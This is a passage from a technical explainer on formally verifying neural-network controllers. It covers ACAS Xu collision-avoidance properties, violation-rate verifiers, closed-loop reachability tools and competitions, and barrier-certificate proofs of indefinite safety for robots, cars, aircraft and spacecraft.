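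Even the best tool, alpha-beta-CROWN, can fail to reach an answer on small boxes of inputs. Ladner and colleagues report results for six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. With 1,000 seconds per query, alpha-beta-CROWN left 5% of 60,000 queries undecided, and 14% of those for one network. Hazard properties tend to leave most inputs unconstrained, so checking them is currently practical mainly for small networks with few inputs.

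### The aircraft networks and their ten properties

The ACAS Xu system advises an aircraft how to turn to avoid another one, called the intruder. Its networks have become the standard test for verifiers. There are 45, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has 300 ReLU units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. The five inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two speeds. The outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed, and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

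Katz and colleagues published ten properties for these networks together with Reluplex:

| Property | Situation | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit |
| 2 | Intruder distant and much slower | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Do not advise "clear of conflict" |
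| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower | Do not advise "clear of conflict" |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Advise "strong right" |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | Advise "clear of conflict" |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | Never advise a strong turn |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left" | Advise "clear of conflict" or "weak left" |
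| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory "weak right" | Advise "strong left" |
| 10 | Intruder far away | Advise "clear of conflict" |

Only properties 3, 4, 5 and 9 require the system to respond to a threat. The other six prevent needless warnings, which could make pilots and autopilots swerve unnecessarily, but a network could satisfy all six by never issuing a warning.

The competition checks the first four properties on all 45 networks and each of the others on a single network, for a total of 186 queries. When the properties were new, a query took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The time limit per query is now 116 seconds.

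Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) found in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* that one of the networks satisfies property 2 throughout the input box, while another breaks it on roughly 1% of the box.

Later researchers extended the list to fifteen. *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, examines a network that satisfies all fifteen. It compares the network's advice with the correct action in a dataset of dangerous encounters and estimates a collision rate of 0.56%. So the field's best-known list does not cover every dangerous encounter.

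### From yes or no to a violation rate

A single counterexample makes a property false, whether the network fails in one small corner of the input box or across half of it. Corsi and colleagues wrote a verifier called ProVe that measures how much of the box violates the property. ProVe splits the box into pieces and compares the ranges of the action scores in each piece. If these ranges prove that the network never chooses the forbidden action in a piece, ProVe counts the piece as safe. If they prove that it always does, ProVe counts the piece as violating. Otherwise, ProVe splits the piece further. The formal violation rate is the violating share of the box's volume.

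In the small network above, with a "turn" score of 0.3, this process would approach a violation rate of about 22%. The violations lie in a strip where x is between 0.15 and 0.2.

ProVe stops splitting at a minimum interval width, which the engineer can set to the precision of the sensor. It uses plain interval arithmetic, which gives loose bounds and so requires more splits, but each piece is independent and a graphics processor can handle many at once. On the fifteen aircraft properties, ProVe took 1,163 seconds and Neurify took 25,527, so ProVe was about 22 times faster. Most of that difference comes from one property that took Neurify more than five hours. Without that property, ProVe was about 7.5 times faster. ProVe was slower than Neurify on four of the fifteen properties.

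"SAT" does not mean the same thing in all of these papers, which matters when comparing them. Corsi and colleagues use it when a network respects a property, while Amir and colleagues use it when the verifier has found a violation.

Corsi and colleagues also tested whether the rate predicts accidents. They used just two properties for the aircraft networks: never turn left when an intruder is close on the left, and never turn right when one is close on the right. They picked six networks with similar rewards in training but different violation rates:

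| Violation rate on the two properties | Estimated collisions |
|---|---|
| About 50% | 14.21% |
| About 40% | 9.34% |
| About 30% | 8.22% |
| About 20% | 5.04% |
| About 10% | 3.71% |
| About 5% | 0.72% |

The last network nearly matched the one that satisfies all fifteen properties. This is decent evidence that a short list of broad hazards can rank networks usefully, though it comes from six chosen networks and one dataset.

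The paper also calls the violation rate an upper bound on the probability of failure, which isn't true in general. A robot using the modified small network would break the property at every step if it stayed 0.18 from an obstacle with its goal further away, even though the network's violation rate is only 22%. The same group's 2020 paper more carefully pointed out that inputs are not equally likely in practice.

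Measuring the rate exactly is harder than finding one counterexample, because the verifier has to determine which parts of the whole box are safe. Marzari and colleagues therefore built a faster version, ε-ProVe, which replaces proved bounds with samples. It runs the network on 3,500 random inputs from each piece of the box and marks the piece as safe if all of them are safe.

If more than 0.5% of a piece is unsafe, the probability that a random input misses the unsafe part is below 0.995. The probability that all 3,500 inputs miss it is below 0.995³⁵⁰⁰, or about one in 40 million. Even with 10,000 pieces, the chance of wrongly marking any such piece as safe is below 0.1%. So with 99.9% confidence, no piece marked as safe is more than 0.5% unsafe.

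ε-ProVe is much faster than an exact count. For a network with two inputs, the exact count took 234 minutes and found that 79.1% of the box was safe, while ε-ProVe took 0.4 seconds and found 78.5%. For a navigation network with 22 inputs, ε-ProVe took a minute and a million plain random samples took 0.6 seconds, but only ε-ProVe gives the location of the safe regions. Both methods rely on samples, so neither can replace a proof.

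### Choosing among 780 robot controllers

Amir and colleagues used yes-or-no verification to choose between Turtlebot controllers that looked equally good. They trained 260 networks with each of three algorithms. DDQN learns to estimate the long-term value of each action, Reinforce adjusts the choice of action directly, and PPO combines the two ideas and limits how much the network can change in one update. Under all three, controllers received a reward of 1 for reaching the target and a penalty of 1 for a collision.

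Each network was checked against six properties. In each of the three collision properties, one of the three front beams reads between 0.135 and 0.185 metres, the other six beams read at least 0.2 metres, and the target is at least 0.2 metres away. The lower limit of 0.135 metres is the distance from the sensor to the edge of the robot.

The three loop properties concern robots that turn on the spot forever. In an alternating loop, the robot turns right, then left, and is back where it started. In a left or right cycle, it makes twelve 30-degree turns in the same direction. The networks always choose the same action for the same input, so a robot that returns to its starting position will repeat the sequence endlessly.

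Marabou answered the 4,680 queries as follows:

| Violation | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle straight ahead | 248 of 260 | 254 of 260 | 197 of 260 |
| Obstacle to the left | 259 of 260 | 255 of 260 | 196 of 260 |
| Obstacle to the right | 258 of 260 | 252 of 260 | 207 of 260 |
| At least one of these collisions | 260 of 260 | 256 of 260 | 236 of 260 |
| Alternating loop | 260 of 260 | 145 of 260 | 214 of 259 |
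| Left cycle | 56 of 133 | 5 of 190 | 26 of 224 |
| Right cycle | 56 of 117 | 120 of 217 | 30 of 228 |

The totals in the last three rows leave out queries that Marabou could not decide. It could not decide more than half of the queries about DDQN cycles, so the true number of faulty networks could be much higher.

PPO produced the safest networks on the collision properties but did worse than Reinforce on alternating loops, so the ranking of training methods depends on which hazards are checked. Only 28 networks passed all three collision checks, and 26 of those failed a loop check. The other two were trained with PPO.

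More training didn't reliably remove faults. The networks came in families of five that shared a random starting point and had increasing amounts of training. Amir and colleagues counted cases where a network satisfied one of the two cycle properties but a later member of its family violated it. They found 21 for DDQN, 10 for Reinforce and 1 for PPO.

The gradient attack takes less computation than Marabou, but it found 88% as many collision violations for the Reinforce networks, 58% as many for PPO and 53% as many for DDQN. An engineer who relied on it would have judged DDQN safer than Reinforce on collisions, although Marabou found almost the same number of violations for both.

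To measure how cautious each network was, Amir and colleagues varied the distance of an obstacle straight ahead and used the verifier to find the shortest distance at which the network might move forward. This was about 0.42 metres for one surviving network and 0.88 metres for the other. The sensors have a range of only one metre, so the second robot moves forward only when the way ahead is almost clear, and it may well fail to reach a target near a wall. This check uses the verifier to find out whether a desirable action is possible, rather than a hazardous one, but it still covers only one decision.

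The group reproduced both collisions and endless loops on the physical Turtlebot, so the faults do not exist only in the simulator or in the verifier's arithmetic.

### What a pass establishes

A pass on a collision property covers one decision, while a pass on a loop property covers two or twelve. Both results hold only for readings that satisfy the precondition, and the exact wording of the query can weaken them further.

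In this study, "forward" counted as a violation only if its score beat the other actions' scores by a set margin. For PPO's collision queries, the margin was 4.821. Amir and colleagues chose it so that the winning action led by less than this in three quarters of ordinary decisions, which let them fairly compare algorithms whose scores have different scales. However, a network could pass while still choosing to drive into an obstacle, as long as "forward" led by less than the margin. The count of 752 faulty networks is therefore a minimum, and the two networks that passed have a weaker guarantee than "never drives into a close obstacle".

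The preconditions also have a gap. Suppose the robot faces a long flat wall 20 centimetres away. No collision property applies, since the front beam reads more than 0.185, so the robot may take a 5-centimetre step forward. It is then 15 centimetres from the wall, and the beams 30 degrees to either side read about 17 centimetres. Every collision property requires all beams except one to read at least 20 centimetres, so again none applies. The robot may take another step, which hits the wall.

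This undermines the argument that the three properties cover every collision with a stationary obstacle. Letting the neighbouring beams take shorter readings would close the gap at 15 centimetres. Checking the network alone can't establish that the first step from 20 centimetres is safe, because that depends on how far the robot moves and what its sensors will read afterwards.

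## Checking the controller together with the system it steers

A robot drives at 2 m/s, and its brakes can take off 2 m/s of speed every second. A verifier has proved that its network brakes whenever an obstacle is within 0.5 metres. To stop from speed v with deceleration a, the robot needs a distance of v²/(2a), which here is 1 metre. It starts braking at half that distance, so it hits the obstacle at

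√(v² − 2a · 0.5) = √(4 − 2) ≈ 1.4 m/s

The hazard property held the whole time.

An engineer who knows the stopping distance can raise the threshold to 1 metre, but that is still too low if the network acts only four times a second. The robot may get a reading of 1.01 metres, carry on, and cover another half metre before its next decision, so the threshold has to be at least 1.5 metres. This minimum depends on the brakes and the time between decisions, neither of which is part of the network, so a verifier needs a model of both to catch the error.

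### Following every run forward

Suppose a better network brakes whenever the obstacle is within 1.6 metres and otherwise keeps the speed constant. It runs four times a second, and the obstacle starts between 1.4 and 1.8 metres away. Forward reachability checks this loop by following all the starting states at once.

The verifier first bounds the network's action. Some starting distances are below 1.6 metres and some are above, so the deceleration could be anything from 0 to 2 m/s². The verifier then uses the dynamics to compute where the whole set of states can lead. In a quarter of a second the robot covers 0.5 metres if it coasts and about 0.44 metres if it brakes, so it ends up between 0.9 and 1.36 metres from the obstacle, at a speed between 1.5 and 2 m/s. This box of distances and speeds is the starting set for the next decision, and the verifier repeats the two steps until the time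 limit. Along the way it checks whether the set overlaps the unsafe set, in which the robot has reached the obstacle and is still moving.

Here the sets do overlap, three decisions later. The trouble comes from one corner of the box, where the robot is 0.9 metres away at 2 m/s and needs 1 metre to stop. But no real run gets to that corner. A robot that starts at 1.4 metres brakes at once, so by then it has already slowed to 1.5 m/s. The verifier stored distance and speed as separate ranges and lost the link between them. Splitting the starting set at 1.6 metres restores it:

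| Starting distance | Action | Distance after 0.25 s | Speed | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 to 1.8 m | Brake or coast | 0.90 to 1.36 m | 1.5 to 2 m/s | Up to 1 m | Undecided |
| 1.4 to 1.6 m | Brake | 0.96 to 1.16 m | 1.5 m/s | 0.56 m | Safe |
| 1.6 to 1.8 m | Coast | 1.1 to 1.3 m | 2 m/s | 1 m | Safe |

Errors like this accumulate because each step starts from a set that is already too large, which allows the network more possible actions and makes the next set larger still.

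Rotation makes the verifier's overestimate worse, an effect researchers call wrapping error. Suppose a robot's possible positions fill a square, and the square rotates by 45 degrees. The smallest upright box around it has twice the area. If the verifier keeps only that box, rotates it, and draws a new box around it after each further 45 degrees, the area doubles each time. After a full circle, the true set is back where it began, but the verifier's box has 256 times its area.

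Shapes that fit the true set of reachable states more closely reduce over-approximation. CORA, one of the leading closed-loop verification tools, uses polynomial zonotopes, which can tilt and bend to follow that set. They take more computation than boxes, particularly when the state has many variables.

Taylor models also keep the links between variables, by storing the state as a polynomial in the starting values plus an interval that covers whatever the polynomial leaves out. If a robot coasts for a quarter of a second from distance d₀ at speed v₀, its new distance is d₀ − 0.25v₀, which preserves the fact that a faster robot ends up closer.

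Most machines don't have such a simple formula. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) describes the usual way to approximate their motion and bound the error. The tool guesses a path, puts it into the equations of motion and integrates to get a better path, and repeats this a few times. Then it picks a trial error interval and runs one more round. If the resulting error fits inside the trial interval, the true motion provably stays within that interval around the computed path. Otherwise the tool enlarges the interval and tries again.

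The network interrupts this process at every decision. Some earlier tools turned the Taylor model into a plain box before passing it to the network, which lost the links the model had kept. Shen and Chou bound the network from above and below with lines of the same slope, so its output is again a formula plus an interval.

### Working back from the collision

Backward reachability starts at the unsafe set and finds the earlier states that lead there. If the braking robot brakes fully and touches the obstacle at speed w, its speed was √(w² + 4d) when it was d metres away. Every state with v² > 4d therefore ends in a collision, whatever the network does. For a particular network, the set of states that lead to a collision is usually larger, because the network may brake late.

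Working backward makes sense when the unsafe set is small and the starting set is huge, as with two aircraft that can approach each other from any direction at any speed. It is also good at finding real failures, because a backward analysis with exact steps ends with a starting state that an engineer can test. When a forward analysis overlaps the unsafe set, the overlap may be due only to error in the analysis, as in the first row of the table. Forward analysis is the more natural choice when the starting set is small and the question covers only the next few seconds.

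The network makes it hard to work backward. An engineer can run the equations of motion in reverse, but many inputs give the same action, so the verifier has to find all the earlier states in which the network would have produced that action.

### ACAS Xu in closed loop

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, avoided this by adding a step that rounds the positions, speeds and headings of the two aircraft to a grid before each decision. The networks can then receive only a limited number of combinations of input values, and the verifier runs them on each one. This works for a network of any size or type, provided it has few input variables.

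These are the 45 aircraft networks on which researchers had mostly checked single-network properties. Bak and Tran wanted to know whether the aircraft actually miss each other. Their assumptions favour the system:

- The intruder flies straight at constant speed.
- The aircraft with the system also keeps a constant speed, and follows each advisory exactly and at once. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3.
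- The sensors are perfect.
- A collision means that the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. The analysis checks for this once a second.

The verifier divides all possible collisions into 1,267,200 small sets, using a grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. Suppose the last advisory in one set was "strong right". The verifier runs the flight equations backward for one second to find where the aircraft must have been. It lists the rounded states there, runs the networks on them and keeps only those in which the advice was "strong right". Then it goes back another second. If no states are left, no collision in that set can happen. If a remaining state has the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart (about ten nautical miles), it lies outside the system's operating range, and the verifier has found a complete path from an ordinary start to a collision.

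The method usually took less than a minute to find an encounter in which the aircraft collided. Bak and Tran replayed these encounters on the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided.

In one encounter, the protected aircraft flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The network commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, and a collision follows about a minute later. As with the braking robot, the response is right, but the aircraft is too slow for it to help. In a second, more worrying case, the slow aircraft has already cleared the path of a fast one coming from behind, and the system turns the slow aircraft back into that path, causing a collision that would not otherwise have happened.

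The result shows that these networks don't prevent collisions in part of their intended range, a question that years of work on single-network properties had left open. Both cases involve a very slow aircraft and an intruder at roughly the speed of sound, which can't be common. The networks also compress the rules of an early prototype, so the result does not show that a system now in service is unsafe.

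Bak and Tran then looked for conditions under which they could prove safety:

| Conditions | Result |
|---|---|
| Full range of speeds | Collisions in the original system |
| Protected aircraft at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s | Proof for the rounded system |
| Protected aircraft at 950 to 1,000 ft/s | Collision in the original system at 964 ft/s |

The proof took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. It covers encounters of any length, since the search continues until no earlier states remain. But it holds only for the system with rounding, so an operator who wants the guarantee has to use the rounding step in flight. Bak and Tran expect this to reduce performance slightly. In the collision at 964 feet per second, the aircraft ended 498.5 feet apart, just inside the limit.

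Simulation would have found only some of these problems. Random encounters at equal altitude ended in a collision an average of 17 times per 1.5 million runs, so testing alone would have shown that the system can fail. However, in 150 million such runs, no collision involved a protected aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 882 feet per second. An engineer who relied on the simulations might have concluded that aircraft flying above 500 feet per second were safe.

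The gain over forward analysis is harder to judge. In 2019, Julian and Kochenderfer proved a similar but smaller system safe for one fixed pair of speeds, which took 227 processor-hours. At the same speeds, Bak and Tran checked the rounded version of the larger networks in 60.6 seconds on 128 virtual processors, or at most about two processor-hours. That is roughly a hundred times less computation, although the two systems differ.

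### The tools of 2026

*Closing the Loop* (September 2026) applies the split-and-bound method of network verifiers to the closed loop. Its tool, CLIPPER, treats the whole run as one calculation in which copies of the network alternate with copies of the dynamics. It encloses the curved parts of the dynamics between flat surfaces, as network verifiers do for the units of a network, so that a single set of bounds can cover the whole calculation. When the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER can split the starting set, a unit of the network, or the set of states at some point mid-run. On two benchmarks, with the same number of pieces, splitting mid-run gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set.

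The paper tests CLIPPER on 12 standard problems, with time divided into discrete steps. It counts ten as solved, against eight for CORA, but on four problems the requirement is false and "solved" only means that the tool computed a reachable set. On the eight problems with something to prove, the score is six to five:

| Problem | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 60.4 s |
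| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 20 | 0.7 s | 2.0 s |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | No proof |
| Simple car driving to a target | 4 | 50 | 79.1 s | 13.3 s |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 30 | 865.1 s | 265.1 s |
| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 30 | 105.5 s | 7.4 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | No proof | No proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | No proof | No proof |

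CORA is faster than CLIPPER on the car and both navigation problems, where the vehicle turns. The likely reason is wrapping error, because CLIPPER stores its sets as axis-aligned boxes.

According to the appendix, CLIPPER never split a unit of the network on these problems, because most of the error came from the dynamics. In the car problem, only 7 of the network's 500 units could be either on or off when the tool first computed the reachable sets. So a faster network verifier would probably not help much with controllers of this size.

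Shen and Chou's DiffReach (May 2026) is designed for speed. It restricts its Taylor models to a simple form that a graphics processor can handle many at once. In the largest test, six quadrotors with a total of 72 state variables fly apart for 100 steps, or two seconds. DiffReach computed the reachable set in about 0.2 seconds. Along the position variables, the set was on average 1.37 times as wide as the spread of 100,000 sampled runs. The test measured speed and tightness but included no safety requirement to prove, so its 72 variables are not directly comparable with the 12 in the quadrotor problem above.

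DiffReach is also differentiable, so it can compute how a small change to the network or to a planned action would change the size of the reachable set. A training algorithm can use this to make a controller easier to verify. A planner can also use it. Shen and Chou ran such a planner on a real robot arm that pushed a T-shaped block, and it produced about ten new plans a second.

Certified sets become looser over longer horizons. For a quadrotor with a neural controller, their median volume was 1.9 times the sampled volume over a short horizon and 18.6 times over a horizon five times as long. The second median excludes the 42% of runs in which the set grew to infinite size. Splitting the starting set into eight parts reduced that median to 6.2 and the share of runs with infinite sets to 24%.

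### The yearly competition

The ARCH-COMP competition gives a broader view because developers run their own tools on shared problems and hardware. The July 2026 report by Sasaki and colleagues covers four tools and 12 benchmarks, some with several versions. The report gives CORA's results for 23 versions. CORA proved that the specification held in 14 and disproved it in 7, although one of the 14 proofs required a smaller starting set. CROWN-Reach, which combines Taylor models with the bounds from alpha-beta-CROWN, also proved 14 and disproved 7. Together, the tools settled 21 of the 23.

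The problems are small, and no network has more than a thousand units or more than 12 inputs. Eight of the 23 versions come from one benchmark, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend. For that benchmark, the tools assumed one fixed pilot response, although the requirement covers every permitted response. The benchmarks and nearly all the outcomes were the same as the year before. The main change was that JuliaReach, another of the tools, got faster. Its longest proof, for a double pendulum, went from 40 minutes to 14.

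One of the two open problems is balancing a pole on a cart. The controller acts 50 times a second and the requirement runs for ten seconds, so errors can build up over 500 decisions. CORA's proof covers a box of starting states with 40% of the original width in each of four dimensions, which is under 3% of the original volume. The other open problem is spacecraft docking, where the speed limit depends on the distance to the other craft. The dynamics are simple, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this curved limit. JuliaReach could prove the requirement for half the original range of starting speeds.

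Whether the quadrotor's controller can be verified, and how quickly, depends on the tool. CORA took 33 seconds to prove that the quadrotor reaches and holds its target altitude. CROWN-Reach took almost an hour and split the starting set into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach could neither prove nor disprove the requirement for the full starting set, and succeeded only when the starting box was one hundredth as wide in each of six dimensions. An engineer with only JuliaReach might have retrained a controller that already met the requirement.

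### What the broader claim costs

Small changes to the model of the machine can reverse the result of a closed-loop analysis. In the competition's single-pendulum problem, the pendulum's angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 second after the start. Three tools proved this for a controller that updates its action 20 times a second. The fourth, immrax, models the action as changing continuously, and it found a run that breaks the requirement. The requirement also fails in *Closing the Loop*, which replaces the smooth motion with 20 straight steps per second. The proofs apply to the real controller only if it holds its action constant between updates, as in the model.

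When engineers don't have equations for the machine, they can train a second network to predict its motion. DiffReach can handle such a network, but Shen and Chou point out that the guarantee then applies to the learned model rather than the machine itself. They suggest adding measured bounds on the model's error. The main practical advantage of a hazard property of the controller alone is that checking it requires no model of the machine, though someone still has to determine a threshold like 1.5 metres.

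The proofs also cover only short periods. The longest run that any competition tool proved safe from the full starting set was 20 seconds, for the cart with the rotating weight, whereas a delivery robot works for hours. Repeating a short proof extends the guarantee only if the robot ends each period back inside the proof's starting set, and a plain collision check doesn't establish that. Guarantees without a time limit usually need a different kind of argument.

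Undecided answers are probably the biggest problem in practice. *Closing the Loop* includes an emergency-braking problem much like the robot's, in which a car must stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. The controller works from camera images, which a second network generates from the distance. Cai, Fan and Bak had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and used 374 hours of graphics-processor time to analyze them. In 3,868 cells, no collision occurred in simulation, but the verifier could not prove the car safe. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these, some just by calculating how far the car could roll. Nobody yet knows whether the car always stops in time in the other 2,752, which are more than a quarter of all the cells.

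## Proving safety for unlimited time

Mitsch points out in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that a closed-loop guarantee lasting only seconds is little evidence that a flight of several hours is safe.

Proofs of safety for unlimited time usually rely on an invariant, a set of states that includes every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the closed loop never leaves. If no single step can take the system out of the set, the system stays in it forever. The verifier therefore checks one step from every state in the set instead of a long run from a small box of starting states.

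### The braking robot's invariant

Engineers often describe an invariant with a barrier function h, which assigns a number to every state. The invariant is the set of states where h is zero or more, and h has to meet these conditions:

h(s) ≥ 0 for every starting state s

h(s) < 0 for every unsafe state s

if h(s) ≥ 0, then h(s′) ≥ 0, where s′ is the state at the next decision

For continuous motion, the last condition becomes a limit on how fast h can fall. A common version requires dh/dt ≥ −γh at every state, for some positive constant γ. The closer h gets to zero, the more slowly it is allowed to fall, so it never becomes negative.

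For the robot that started braking too late, a barrier function follows from the stopping distance. If the robot is d metres from a stationary obstacle, moves at speed v and can brake at a, let

h = d − v²/(2a)

This is the space that would be left after an emergency stop. Under full braking, the distance shrinks at rate v and the speed at rate a, so

dh/dt = −v + (2v · a)/(2a) = −v + v = 0

Full braking keeps h constant, and the robot stops with h metres to spare. The robot that crashed had h = 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 when it began to brake, so it was already outside the invariant and could not avoid the crash.

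A robot that always brakes is useless, so the controller also needs to know when it may keep driving. Suppose it makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. If it holds its speed until the next decision, it covers another 0.1v metres, so it may do this only if

d − 0.1v − v²/(2a) ≥ 0

Otherwise it has to brake fully. Either way, h is still at least zero at the next decision.

### What the guarantee costs in speed

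This rule limits the robot's speed even in an empty hall. If the sensors have a range of 1 metre, there could always be an obstacle just beyond it. With brakes of 2 m/s², the robot needs 0.1v + v²/4 ≤ 1, which gives a top speed of about 1.8 m/s. Other values give other limits:

| Sensor range | Braking | Time between decisions | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 2 m/s² | 0.1 s | 1.8 m/s |
| 1 m | 2 m/s² | 0.25 s | 1.6 m/s |
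| 1 m | 1 m/s² | 0.1 s | 1.3 m/s |
| 2 m | 2 m/s² | 0.1 s | 2.6 m/s |

The engineer has to use the worst values that can occur. A robot that usually brakes at 2 m/s² but at only 1 m/s² on a wet floor must keep to 1.3 m/s everywhere, unless it can detect when the floor is wet. If people may walk towards the robot at 1 m/s, the limit for the robot in the first row drops to about 1 m/s, and this ensures only that the robot has stopped before they meet.

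A hazard property such as "brake when an obstacle is within 0.5 metres" sets no speed limit, so a robot that has to satisfy only this property can finish its deliveries sooner. A robot that drives more slowly takes longer but is protected against an obstacle that may never appear. Whether the protection is worth the delay depends on how heavy the robot is and who walks in its corridors.

### Searching for a barrier function

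Nobody has a simple formula like this for most machines. Engineers can instead train a second neural network to act as the barrier function. They train it on a finite sample of states and penalise it wherever it breaks one of the conditions. When the penalty reaches zero, a verifier searches all the other states for one that breaks a condition. If it finds one, the engineers add that state and some of its neighbours to the training sample, then train and verify again. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no violations are left.

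The loop can also run for ever, or until the engineers give up, even when a different barrier function would have worked.

Li and colleagues explain that their verifier accepts only boxes of inputs, while an invariant usually has a curved edge. Any box around the braking robot's invariant also contains states such as 2 m/s at 0.2 metres from an obstacle, where a crash is certain. A check that requires the robot to stay safe from every state in the box is therefore likely to fail even if the barrier function is valid. The check should instead require that, for every state in the box, h is either negative now or at least zero after the next step, so that states outside the invariant pass automatically.

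### Docking a spacecraft

Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, used this loop on a simulated 12-kilogram spacecraft that docks with another in two dimensions. The state has two position and two velocity variables, and the controller sets the thrust in each direction. The speed limit falls as the craft approaches its target, from about 0.22 m/s at 10 metres to 0.2 m/s at contact.

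Ordinary training produced controllers that docked but did not reliably obey the speed limit. In 4,000 simulated runs, a network with two layers of 32 units docked every time but stayed safe in only 5% of runs. A network with two layers of 64 units docked and stayed safe every time, but larger networks are harder to verify. The group chose a controller with two layers of 20 units and a certificate network with two layers of 30, and trained them together. The method therefore produces a new controller along with its proof, rather than certifying an existing one.

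The certificate V uses the opposite sign convention, so high values mean danger. V must be at most β at every starting state and at least α at every unsafe state, where α is larger than β. From any state where V is at most β, V must also fall by at least a small fixed amount at each step until the craft reaches its goal. Since V never rises above β, the craft cannot enter an unsafe state. This required decrease, borrowed from Lyapunov functions, also proves that the craft eventually reaches its goal.

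The average docking run took at least 50 steps, so a direct check of whole runs would have needed at least 50 linked copies of the controller. The certificate needs only one step at a time. Even so, the basic method almost always failed. Mandal and colleagues allowed 12 hours per attempt and made five attempts for each starting area:

| Method | Width of starting square | Successful attempts | Time |
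|---|---|---|---|
| Basic certificate | 2 m | 1 of 5 | Within the 12-hour limit |
| Basic certificate | 4 to 10 m | None | Over 12 hours |
| Filtered certificate | 4 m | 5 of 5 | 1.9 hours on average |
| Filtered certificate | 6 m | 2 of 5 | 1.8 hours on average |
| Filtered certificate | 8 or 10 m | None | Over 12 hours |
| Chain of five filtered certificates | 22 m | 5 of 5 for the last stage | 5.7 hours at best, 7.7 on average |

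A filtered certificate has fixed values for goal states and unsafe states, so the network only has to learn values for the other states. The verifier also has one fewer condition to check.

The chain extends the guarantee to a larger set of starting states. The first controller brings the craft to the dock from a small area. Each later controller starts from a larger area and only has to reach states that an earlier certificate already covers. A simple switch selects the active controller. Both total times for the chain count only the fastest attempt at each of the first four stages, so running all the attempts one after another would take much longer.

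The timed runs use a simpler safety rule than the full task. Their unsafe set is everything outside a square that extends one metre beyond the starting square on each side, and the paper describes separately how to add the speed limit. The proofs cover only the moments at which the controller acts, not the motion in between. In the original task the craft can start 150 metres away, so the certificates cover only the final approach.

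Still, the alternatives did worse. Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, tried forward, backward and grid-based reachability on the same docking problem, and none produced a guarantee. The grid method divides the states into cells and checks which cells can lead to which. No matter how small the cells were, it kept finding loops in which the craft might circle forever.

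### From the physics to a property of the network

When engineers already know an invariant, as with the braking robot, they can prove a general rule about the physics once and then check that the network satisfies it, instead of training an invariant. Teuber and colleagues do this with differential dynamic logic (dL), a logic for systems that alternate between decisions and continuous motion. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the proofs.

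The proof about the physics replaces the network with a control envelope, a rule that specifies which actions a controller may take in each state. The braking robot's envelope always allows full braking. It also allows any other acceleration u that leaves enough room to stop after the next T seconds. The engineer uses induction in dL, with h ≥ 0 as the invariant, to prove that a robot that stays within this envelope never hits the obstacle, however long it drives.

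A method called ModelPlex then turns the envelope into a formula about one state and one action. For the robot, the network has to satisfy this property:

d − v²/(2a) ≥ 0 ⇒ full braking, or d − (vT + uT²/2) − (v + uT)²/(2a) ≥ 0

The terms in brackets are the distance covered before the next decision and the speed at that point. If the robot would stop before then, the formula needs an extra case. If the property holds for every input, Teuber and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the robot and network together are safe for unlimited time.

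This has the same form as a hazard property. The network verifier needs no model of the motion, because the formula from the dL proof already accounts for it. After retraining the network, an engineer has to repeat only the network check.

As in the vancomycin proof, a one-step property is enough, but only if a proof shows that satisfying it at every step keeps the system safe indefinitely. "Brake within 0.5 metres" is also a one-step property, but no proof relates that distance to what the brakes can do.

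Proving safety for unlimited time requires checking a harder formula. It contains v², and most network verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues wrote a tool, N³V, that encloses each curve between straight segments, splits the problem into pieces and passes them to an ordinary verifier. Some of the counterexamples the verifier returns are false alarms caused by the straight segments, so N³V checks every counterexample exactly, one linear region of the network at a time.

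### Cruise control and aircraft

Teuber and colleagues first tested this on a car that approaches another from behind and must not hit it. Each check took between 47 and 300 seconds. A network with four layers of 64 units chose unsafe actions on about 3% of its inputs, some of which led to crashes. They retrained it twice, starting about 13% of the practice runs in the regions where N³V had found counterexamples. The retrained network was safe for trips of any length except when the cars were very close together, where the car would still need a separate emergency brake.

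N³V's developers also ran four closed-loop tools from 2022 on 0.009% of the same state space. One took 711 seconds to prove that the car was safe for a tenth of a second, and the others returned no result. N³V took 124 seconds to prove safety for unlimited time. The gap is very large, though the comparison is the developers' own and closed-loop tools have improved since.

The group's system for advising aircraft to climb or descend has a separate network of 270 ReLU units for each previous advisory. The group took its envelope and invariant from an earlier dL proof for collision avoidance, and covered every network input in which the other aircraft flies level.

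| Previous advisory | Result | Time for the full analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Proved safe | 0.35 hours |
| Do not descend | Proved safe | 0.28 hours |
| Six stronger advisories to climb or descend | All unsafe | 3.7 to 5.5 hours each |

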